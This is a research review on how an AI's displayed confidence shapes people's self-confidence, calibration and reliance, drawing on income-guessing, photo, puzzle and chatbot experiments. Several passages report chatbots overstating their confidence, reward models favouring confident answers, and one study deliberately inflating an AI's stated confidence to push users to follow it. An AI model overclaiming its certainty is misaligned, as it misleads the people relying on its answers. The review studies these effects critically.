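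This doesn't prove that they reasoned well. Participants without feedback had no way to check whether an AI that displayed "80%" was right 80% of the time. They may have simply copied the AI's stated confidence, which happened to be accurate. With a well-calibrated AI, copying and careful reasoning lead to nearly the same average, so this experiment can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues combined people who had agreed with the AI all along and people who had switched. Reporting joint confidence separately for the two groups would have helped. People who reasoned carefully should be surer after agreeing than after switching, by about 6 points on the corrected figures and 19 on the uncorrected ones, while people who only copied would show no difference if the AI's stated confidence was the same in both cases.

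### Agreement as a reason for the drift

Bayes' rule doesn't directly justify the drift in self-confidence, because participants rated their own answers before they knew whether the AI agreed. Li and colleagues think the main cause is imitation, conscious or not, as in studies of human pairs. Bayes' rule also suggests that participants without feedback might have used the AI to work out how good they were themselves.

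Suppose she believes that the AI is right 80% of the time and notices that it agrees with her on 69% of questions. If she assumes that their mistakes are independent, her own accuracy a must satisfy:

0.69 = 0.80 × a + 0.20 × (1 − a)

That gives a = 0.49 ÷ 0.60, or about 82%, while her real accuracy is 64%. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on only 58% of questions, and her estimate would have been correct. Her estimate is too high only because she counts shared mistakes as evidence that she is doing well.

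Without doing this sum, people could naturally think, "It keeps agreeing with me, so I must be fairly good at this." That thought would pull their confidence towards roughly 82%, almost exactly the AI's level, and so lower it for anyone who had started at 95%. The effect would appear in all three roles, because participants could see the AI's answers in each, and it would be weaker with feedback. Imitation would produce the same results.

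Li and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answers without its confidence. Such a group could help tell the two explanations apart, because its members' confidence should drift if people infer their own ability from agreeing with an AI they believe is good, but not if they copy the displayed number. *As Confidence Aligns* is usually taken to be about copying, and it may well be, but the results would look much the same if people were inferring their ability instead.

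*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides a partial substitute. Participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, and later saw an explanation for it. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their average confidence was 3.66 before they saw the AI's answer, 3.61 after they saw it and 3.81 after they saw the explanation. So seeing an AI's answer without an explanation need not make people more confident on average, even though it made these participants more accurate. But the average combines cases where the AI agreed with them, which should raise confidence, and cases where it disagreed, which should often lower it. We can also infer little from it about how people rate themselves on the next question.

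### Would self-confidence have changed without an AI?

The experiment also had no group that answered all 120 questions alone. Each stage had its own set of 40 questions, the same for everyone, so the middle stage differed from the first in its questions as well as in the presence of the AI. Li and colleagues did not match the sets for difficulty. Accuracy was flat across the stages, which makes it unlikely that participants became surer because they had become better. But flat accuracy doesn't rule out that they grew more comfortable with the task without improving at it.

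One result suggests that growing comfort with the task doesn't fully explain the change in confidence. If participants had only been getting used to the slider and the profiles, their confidence should have kept rising in the last stage. Instead, the gap between their confidence and the AI's widened again slightly once the AI was gone. Li and colleagues also note that some participants who began more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI can't simply have raised everyone's confidence. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people whose average confidence is unusually high in one stage tend to be less confident in the next, with or without an AI, an effect called regression to the mean.

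The missing control group matters because self-confidence can evidently shift during a session for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. A random half got ChatGPT's advice on the second and third events, while the other half planned those events without it. Nobody got advice on the first and fourth. Between the first event and the fourth, people's confidence in their own planning fell slightly, and equally in both groups.

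The same result mildly supports Li and colleagues' account. The group with advice didn't differ in confidence on the fourth event, which suggests that help from an AI isn't enough by itself to change how sure people are afterwards. ChatGPT didn't state how confident it was in its advice, which might explain the lack of a difference. But planning a dinner party is very different from guessing incomes, and people got only two rounds of advice, compared with 40 in Li and colleagues' experiment.

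Li and colleagues also did not vary how confident the AI was. Every participant worked with the same AI, whose confidence averaged 80.4%. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) writes that people who had worked with a "high-confidence AI" stayed surer afterwards, and calls the transfer of confidence a robust mechanism. But the experiment had no low-confidence AI for comparison. Showing that people's confidence follows the AI's requires changing the AI's confidence and checking whether theirs changes too. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, and others have since done this.

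### Who ends up worse calibrated

To see whom a move towards 80.4% helps and whom it harms, Li and colleagues sort participants into four types.

| Type of participant | Middle stage | Last stage | Effect of moving towards the AI's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: overconfident, surer than the AI | 25 | 29 | Better calibration |
| B: overconfident, less sure than the AI | 201 | 194 | Worse calibration |
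| C: underconfident, surer than the AI | 0 | 0 | Worse calibration |
| D: underconfident, less sure than the AI | 44 | 47 | Better at first, then possibly worse |

Three-quarters of the participants were overconfident but less sure than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time but 72% sure on average is 8 points too sure, and if working with the AI raises her confidence to 78%, she is 14 points too sure. An underconfident participant who is right 70% of the time but only 62% sure benefits as the AI raises her confidence to 70%. If her confidence keeps rising to 78%, she is 8 points too sure, an error as large as the one she started with.

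Nobody was both underconfident and more confident than the AI. This is unsurprising, because such a person would need an accuracy above 80.4%, and the group averaged 64% with little variation. The mix of types therefore reflects this AI and this task. With a less accurate, less confident AI, more people would start out more confident than the AI, and lowering their confidence towards its level could improve calibration for many of them.

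The evidence that calibration got worse is weaker than it looks in the table. Li and colleagues report that among overconfident participants who were less confident than the AI, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher expected calibration error (a correlation of −0.80 between the error and the distance from the AI, with accuracy held constant). But if such a person is right 64% of the time, confidence closer to the AI's 80.4% is also further from their accuracy. We would therefore expect this correlation whether or not the AI changed anyone's confidence. Comparing each person's calibration error before and after working with the AI would have been a more direct test.

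The researchers also found that more confident participants were slightly more accurate in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17). In the middle stage, the correlation was 0.06 and no longer significant. They conclude that the link between confidence and accuracy had broken down. But the link was already weak in the first stage, when confidence accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The difference between the two correlations is also not statistically significant in a rough test that treats the stages as separate samples of 270 people (p is about 0.18).

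Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident users with an AI that displays lower confidence. This might lower the users' confidence, but the AI's stated confidence would be misleading unless it really is less accurate.

### Worse calibration went with ignoring the AI

Among the 90 participants with an AI adviser, those with a higher calibration error tended to under-rely on the AI more (a correlation of 0.34) and over-rely on it less (−0.23), contrary to the usual worry that people will follow a confident AI blindly. Their joint decisions also tended to be less accurate (−0.22).

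Li and colleagues' explanation is that most badly calibrated participants were overconfident, and overconfident people don't take advice. If so, an AI's confidence can raise users' own confidence enough that they overrule the AI. Other research also links confidence to rejecting AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to that answer when it differed from the participant's own. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI.

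Differences in accuracy alone could produce the same three correlations. Over-reliance and under-reliance are shares of all questions, so each depends on how often a person has the chance to make that mistake. Someone who is often wrong has many chances to reject a correct answer from the AI and few chances to abandon a correct answer of their own. Suppose two people differ only in accuracy. Both are 75% sure on average, both stick to their own answer in half of their disagreements with the AI, and both make mistakes that are independent of the AI's.

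| | Right 75% of the time | Right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 points | 20 points |
| Wrong at first, AI right | 20% of questions | 36% of questions |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 18% |
| Right at first, AI wrong | 15% of questions | 11% of questions |
| Over-reliance | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Joint decisions that are right | 77.5% | 67.5% |

Although both people treat the AI's advice the same way, the less accurate one is worse calibrated, under-relies more, over-relies less and makes worse joint decisions. These correlations, unlike those for the four types, don't hold accuracy constant. Some of the pattern may still come from confidence, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

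In the peer role, the more confident party's answer becomes the joint decision. If a participant is usually 70% sure and the AI is usually around 80% sure, the AI's answer will mostly be chosen, which is mostly better because the AI is more accurate. If her usual confidence rises to 80%, her answer will be chosen about half the time. This helps only if she is surest on the questions where she is right and the AI is wrong. In this role, worse calibration was associated with wrongly following the AI more often (0.33), wrongly following the person more often (0.57) and less accurate joint decisions (−0.43).

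### When the AI is wrong

The experiment's reported results don't show whether people's confidence follows the AI's when the AI is wrong, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. The AI got 8 of the 40 questions wrong, so the data to test this must exist, but Li and colleagues report joint confidence only as an average over all questions or split by whether the person ended up agreeing with the AI. The average gap could be small even if confidence dropped sharply on those eight questions.

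Judging by the rates of accuracy and agreement, a typical participant would have been right at first on about three of the eight questions the AI got wrong, and might have let the AI talk her out of those answers. On the other five or so, she would have made the same mistake as the AI. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared only three. Over-reliance and under-reliance don't cover shared mistakes, since both concern disagreements. But when a person and the AI make the same mistake, their agreement makes her surer of something false, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to look again.

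Even an ideal reasoner would be too sure of her answer on questions that she and the AI both get wrong. If she can't tell those questions from the rest, she should be about 82% sure whenever the AI agrees with her. High confidence in a shared mistake is therefore not by itself a sign of irrationality. It is more informative to compare how sure people are when the AI is wrong and when it is right. If they were less sure when it was wrong, that would mean they had some sense of its mistakes.

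Two other studies compared people's confidence when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and found little or no difference. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.7 when it was incorrect. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles with help from a GPT model, and their confidence rose whether or not the model's label matched the reference label. When the model's labels were entirely at odds with the reference labels, the share of participants' labels that matched the reference fell from 26% to 18%.

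## Experiments that vary how sure the AI sounds

The AI's stated confidence was the same for everyone in the income-guessing experiment, but other researchers have varied it, in some cases while holding the AI's accuracy fixed. Most of them measured whether people accepted the AI's answer, and fewer measured how sure people felt. Acceptance doesn't establish confidence, because people can take an AI's answer without feeling sure of it, or keep their own answer and trust it less than before.

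### Does confidence alone win acceptance?

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual speakers hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the first words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", without the answer, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on the reply about 65% of the time when the opening was strongly worded, and less often when it was hedged. The experiment measured only whether people accepted a reply. The result should hold mainly when people don't know the answer themselves, since the researchers picked questions that would be too hard for most participants.

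How much people relied on confident wording varied by language. Each participant answered half the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge gives little warning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't protect its Japanese readers, who took less notice of the hedges.

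Rathi and colleagues combine these figures with the models' error rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. About 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were wrong, and about 15% in Japanese:

English: 0.66 × 0.11 = about 7%

Japanese: 0.79 × 0.15 = about 12%

For a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the Japanese figure was 55%. The multiplication assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That was true in the experiment, where nobody saw the answers, but a real user who reads the whole reply might notice that a wrong answer makes no sense. The error rates also come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography trivia. The comparison between languages is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

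Before their work on income guessing, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, in an experiment reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered, saw the AI's full answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. Li and colleagues measured acceptance, accuracy and trust in the AI, but not self-confidence.

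| | AI states 60% | AI states 70% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

A 20-point difference in the AI's stated confidence changed how often people adopted its advice by 30 points, although the AI was equally accurate in all three groups. Compared with the well-calibrated AI, the overconfident AI led people to adopt more wrong advice (41% against 28%), and the underconfident AI led them to reject more correct advice (83% against 73%). The AI was wrong on only 30% of questions, so these rates can't be shares of all questions and aren't comparable with the over-reliance and under-reliance figures for income guessing.

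Participants mostly didn't notice the miscalibration. After ten practice photos without feedback, Li and colleagues asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI chose correctly, fewer than expected from guessing. Most thought its confidence was about right. They didn't trust the AI detectably more or less than people with the calibrated AI did, so they seem to have adopted its answers more often because of the numbers on the screen rather than a higher opinion of the system.

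Fregosi and colleagues tested a more drastic mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and then saw advice from a simulated AI scripted to be right on exactly ten. The advice came with an Italian phrase saying the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. Every participant saw both advice that the researchers counted as calibrated (highly confident when right, slightly confident when wrong) and advice they counted as miscalibrated (highly confident when wrong, slightly confident when right).

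Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated confidence and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated confidence. Part of that gap follows from the definitions. Wrong advice can't help anyone, and someone who follows highly confident advice will gain on the calibrated puzzles and lose on the miscalibrated ones. The result therefore shows that people followed the labels, and that doing so led to mistakes when the labels were backwards. Among people who had been right at first, the ratio comparing giving in to wrong advice with resisting it was 0.14 when the AI was slightly confident and 0.46 when it was highly confident. Among people who had been wrong, the ratio comparing rejecting correct advice with accepting it was 0.54 for calibrated advice and 6.29 for miscalibrated advice. A ratio above 1 means that rejecting the advice was more common.

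However, all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. If a wrong answer labelled highly confident was also more tempting, both the puzzle and the label would have made people more likely to accept it. The experiment on city photos doesn't have this weakness, since it varied confidence between groups. Fregosi and colleagues also recorded self-confidence before and after the advice, but they report the change only as part of a combined score for appropriate reliance, so their experiment is evidence about acceptance and accuracy.

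Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when its confidence was calibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), though nobody had told them which advice was calibrated. They rated highly confident advice 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87, a difference five times as large. Developers who rely on such ratings would have a much stronger reason to make an AI sound sure than to make its confidence accurate.

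### Telling people that the AI overclaims

Most people don't notice when an AI is overconfident, so Li and colleagues tried telling another 126 people how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Before the practice photos, participants read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They learned after each practice photo whether the answers were right, and saw overall scores at the end.

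This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and they adopted wrong advice less often than people who had not been warned (32% against 41%). But they also rejected correct advice more often (80% against 73%). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without the warning and well below the 12.5-point gain with a calibrated AI. People who learned that the AI overstated its confidence also thought its answers were worse, though they were just as accurate as the answers the other groups received.

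The AI in the experiment was about 10 points too confident, so an ideal user would have subtracted about 10 points from every percentage and otherwise used its advice as before. The warning may have made that harder, because its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Anyone who took the example as a guide would have subtracted twice as much as they should have. The finding that disclosure leads to under-reliance should therefore hold for a general warning with a rough example, but it might not hold for one that gives the size of the error. The comparison is also weaker than those within each experiment because it is between two separately recruited samples. However, the same feedback changed almost nothing for people with a calibrated AI, so the feedback alone probably didn't make people rely on the AI less.

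### When exaggeration helps

An earlier experiment found that an overconfident AI improved people's decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, spot sarcasm and guess incomes from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same slider, and could then move their marker. Confident answers earned them more if right and less if wrong. The "AI" advice was really the average of earlier participants' answers, and the researchers truthfully told everyone that it was about 80% accurate.

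With honest confidence, people left their answer where it was about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to build a model of how people react to advice, which predicts first whether someone will move the marker at all and then how far. They then searched for the exaggeration that would produce the most accurate final answers according to the model. If p is the AI's original confidence in the answer it recommends, the confidence on display was:

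L = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αL + β))

When α = 1 and β = 0, the AI's displayed confidence equals its original confidence. Raising β lifts the lowest confidence the AI can show, and raising α makes displayed confidence climb faster as the original rises. When both are 1, for example, an original confidence of 55% is displayed as 77%, 70% as 86% and 90% as 96%. The recommended answers stay the same, and those with the highest original confidence still show the highest confidence.

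According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from the researchers' own institute, the exaggerated advice raised final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points compared with honest advice. People also became roughly 5 to 15% more confident in their correct answers. The results were the same in a further sample from the United Kingdom.

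The article's explanation is that the AI was more accurate than its users, who relied on it too little. People were right 64% to 73% of the time alone and 74% to 77% of the time after honest advice, but they would have been right about 80% of the time if they had always copied the advice. Anything that made them follow it more often was therefore likely to make them more accurate.

On the city photos, by contrast, people helped by the calibrated AI did better than the AI itself. They were right about 65% of the time alone and about 77% with its help, a gain of 11.9 points, while the AI was right 70% of the time. They must have been following it selectively, keeping many of their own correct answers where it was wrong. Pushing such people to follow the AI more often lowers their accuracy toward its 70%.

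| | AI right | People right alone | Distortion of the AI's confidence | Result, compared with better-calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | About 80% | 64–73% | Raised throughout, order kept | 2 to 6 points more accurate |
| Li and colleagues | 70% | About 65% | 10 points too high on average | Gain of 7.2 points, not 11.9 |
| Fregosi and colleagues | 50% | About 26% | High when wrong, low when right | Gain of 2 points, not 20 |

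Miscalibrated confidence removed almost all of the benefit of the simulated AI in the logic puzzles, even though the AI was right nearly twice as often as people in a pilot study had been on their own. That experiment swapped high and low confidence labels, which destroys the ranking of the AI's answers and leads users to follow it on the wrong questions. If every percentage is raised instead, the ranking stays intact and users can still tell the AI's stronger answers from its weaker ones.

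Exaggerating the AI's confidence should therefore help only when the AI is clearly more accurate than its users, they follow its advice too rarely, and it still expresses more confidence in the answers that are more likely to be right. A developer can rarely be sure of all this for every user and task. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method misleads users and write that it isn't suitable for practical use.

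### Do people become surer?

There is less evidence about self-confidence than about acceptance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference is small but clear, and it didn't depend on which kind of explanation the AI gave. The AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation in confidence that other factors left unexplained, while the correctness of its advice accounted for 3%. People's confidence thus followed how sure the AI was more closely than whether it was right. (If the AI was also surer on easier questions, some of the difference would come from the questions.)

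This fits the finding that exaggerated advice made people more confident in their correct answers. The result might differ with an adviser people distrust, since participants in that experiment knew the advice was 80% accurate. These experiments measured confidence in decisions people made with the advice in front of them, and none shows the gradual rise in confidence seen in income guessing, where people became surer of answers they gave before seeing the AI's.

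### From numbers to words

Chatbots seldom attach a percentage to an answer, so users have to judge from the text how likely it is to be right. A model has something like an internal confidence, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer before it produces one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the estimates of 301 people, who read only the model's answer and explanation and judged the chance that the model was right. The experiment measured participants' confidence in the AI's answer rather than their confidence in themselves.

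The researchers measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. So the internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

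On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers had picked questions that spanned a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and Google's PaLM 2 only 50%. People used to a chatbot that is mostly right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions, so the size of the error may not be the same on everyday questions. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

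In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used questions that most participants couldn't have answered alone. They had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Each step up in stated certainty raised people's confidence in the answer. People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

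To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probability, the researchers then looked only at responses where it already did, such as doubtful answers that began with "I am not sure". People's confidence in these responses was closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result is promising, but it comes from filtering existing responses. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose "I am sure" was consistently reliable. People might learn to use such a chatbot even better, or they might stop paying attention to its wording.

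A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, some much less certain than others, but a single "I am somewhat sure" applies to all of them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether giving more detail about uncertainty helps. All 192 participants saw the same eight difficult medical questions and chatbot answers, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the text with its most uncertain words shaded in red. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers measured participants' acceptance of the answers and their self-confidence.

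| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Opened a link | 56% | No clear change | 32% | No clear change |
| Right answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading single words made people agree with the AI more often without clearly changing how sure they were of their own answers. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less sure of their own answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. None of the displays improved accuracy. The shading may have increased agreement because unshaded text looked as if it had been checked, although a model can assign a high probability to every word of a false sentence.

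The scores for each step had the most surprising effect. People who saw them were less sure of their answers, but they searched the web on only 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed to give people a way to judge the answer without leaving the page. The same could happen with any display of uncertainty that looks thorough, so we can't assume that people who feel less sure will check more. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences.

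### Does a chatbot's stated confidence deserve belief?

Relying on an AI's confidence helps people only if that confidence indicates whether the AI is right. Recent evidence suggests that chatbots' stated confidence is a rather weak indicator. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then later showed each model its answer and had it choose between giving a user that answer and replying "I don't know". For four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The same models' internal probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80.

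Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUC was typically 0.13 higher for standing by the answer when models rated their confidence in words, and 0.20 higher when they gave a number. The difference remained after Kumaran statistically removed the overlap between stated confidence and the internal probabilities, and the pattern also appeared in four models that reason step by step. When a chatbot says "I'm 95% sure", that is therefore a better guide to whether it will stick to its answer than to whether the answer is right.

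AUC measures only whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a model could score well and still overstate its confidence throughout. On a set of hard exam questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B reported 100 out of 100 confidence more than 98% of the time but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It overclaimed so heavily that Kumaran had to leave its numbers out of part of the analysis.

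Much of this overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training, using the probabilities the models assigned to exam answers. On average, training raised accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised the expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Presenting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rose from 0.07 before training to 0.17 in a chat.

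Some direct evidence now supports the idea that training on raters' choices favours confident-sounding answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others, who found that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, often scored confident responses higher whether or not the responses were correct.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. They showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be right. When models gave their ratings in words, they rated their "own" answer about 27 points higher on average, and when they gave percentages, 18 points higher. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduced its overconfidence without any retraining. The models in this comparison have between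 4 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The leading commercial chatbots are larger and may be better calibrated.

### An AI that states 95% and is right 60% of the time

Bayes' rule shows how much damage an overclaiming AI can do to someone who reasons perfectly but believes what it states. Take the person from the income-guessing calculation, who is right 64% of the time. Her AI states 95% confidence in every answer but is right only 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the AI agrees with her, she works out:

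how sure she feels = (0.64 × 0.95) ÷ (0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.05) = 0.608 ÷ 0.626 = 97%

The same sum with the AI's real accuracy gives:

how often she is right = (0.64 × 0.60) ÷ (0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40) = 0.384 ÷ 0.528 = 73%

Agreement with a mediocre AI is still worth something, and she is entitled to become 9 points surer. She becomes 33 points surer. Disagreements are worse for her:

| | How sure she feels | How often she is right |
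|---|---|---|
| The AI agrees with her | 97% | 73% |
| The AI disagrees and she switches to its answer | 91% | 46% |

If she switches every time they disagree, she gets 60% of questions right, fewer than she would have alone, and her confidence averages about 94%. The only error in her reasoning is the number she started from.

She could in principle discover that the AI is overconfident without ever learning the right answers. If it were 95% accurate, it would agree with her on 63% of questions, but it agrees on only 53%. Over 40 questions, that is 21 agreements instead of the expected 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. She might also draw the wrong conclusion from the low agreement rate. If she trusts the 95%, an agreement rate of 53% implies that she is right only 53% of the time, so she would lose faith in her own judgement while feeling almost certain of the answers she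 reaches with the AI.

Shared mistakes would hide the problem completely. If the same clues misled her and the AI often enough that they agreed on 63% of questions, they would agree as often as she would with an AI that was 95% accurate. She would still feel 97% sure whenever they agreed, but she would be right in only 69% of those cases.

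## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

When an AI is mostly right, as in the income-guessing experiment, following its advice is sensible, so it is hard to tell over-trust from good judgment. If researchers make the AI wrong half the time, or nearly always, careless copying should make people's answers measurably worse.

However, participants don't know that the researchers have arranged for the AI to be wrong, and many will have used chatbots that are usually right. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI she has good reason to trust is mistaken but not necessarily careless.

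### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

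The three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants. Most could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and a short explanation. Participants didn't have to open the chat or accept its answer.

In Study 1, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14. The paper's abstract gives the loss as 15.

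The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so on average people with access to it got about 51% right, slightly more than people without it. Copying every answer would have given about 50%, so following the chatbot was not a poor strategy for the average participant. The 14-point loss is therefore weaker evidence of foolish trust than it seems.

The increase in confidence is harder to justify, because it was larger than the increase in accuracy. At the end of Study 1, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers at an average of 77.0% with access to the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Access therefore raised confidence by 11.7 points and accuracy by about 5. Participants overestimated their accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 points without it.

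Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their average confidence was 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% on the single puzzle that each of them did without it. They were more often right on the answers they felt surer of. But their confidence was almost the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, even though they got 74.4% of the puzzles right when it was right and 37.7% when it was wrong.

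### What the 80% and 73% figures count

Two figures are in circulation for how often participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. The 80% figure comes from Study 1 (79.8%, to be exact). It counts only puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong and the participant opened the chat, which happened on 52.8% of the puzzles with a wrong answer waiting. As a share of all such puzzles, the figure is much lower:

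0.528 × 0.798 = 42%

The 73% figure (73.2% before rounding) is the same measure pooled over all three experiments, including participants under time pressure and participants who earned money for right answers. Participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in another 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

Neither figure shows how often the chatbot cost someone a right answer, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the chat had no effect on people who left it closed. The whole 14.3-point loss in Study 1 then comes from the puzzles on which people opened it:

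14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points

For every 100 wrong answers that participants saw, they accepted about 80, and around 27 of those replaced a right answer. In most of the other cases, the participant would probably have been wrong without the chatbot too.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. They count each of the AI's wrong answers as surrender if the participant accepted it and as offloading if the participant rejected and corrected it.

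But accepting an answer doesn't show how closely someone examined it. A participant counts as having surrendered even if they worked out "10 cents" themselves before finding the same answer in the chat, or read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Participants who reported more trust in AI accepted wrong answers more often, as one would expect if surrender were common. But they rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

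### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit lowered the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who opened the chat at least twice got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

The time limit didn't clearly make people more willing to accept wrong answers. Those who opened the chat accepted 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. A pooled analysis of all three experiments found that time pressure made acceptance more likely relative to successful correction (p = 0.044). But under time pressure, more of the people who rejected the chatbot's answer failed to find the right one. People under time pressure may have been just as willing to reject the answer but had too little time to replace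 it.

Study 3 tested payment and feedback together. Some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The others received no such payment or feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
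| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected, if the chat was open | 20.0% | 42.3% |

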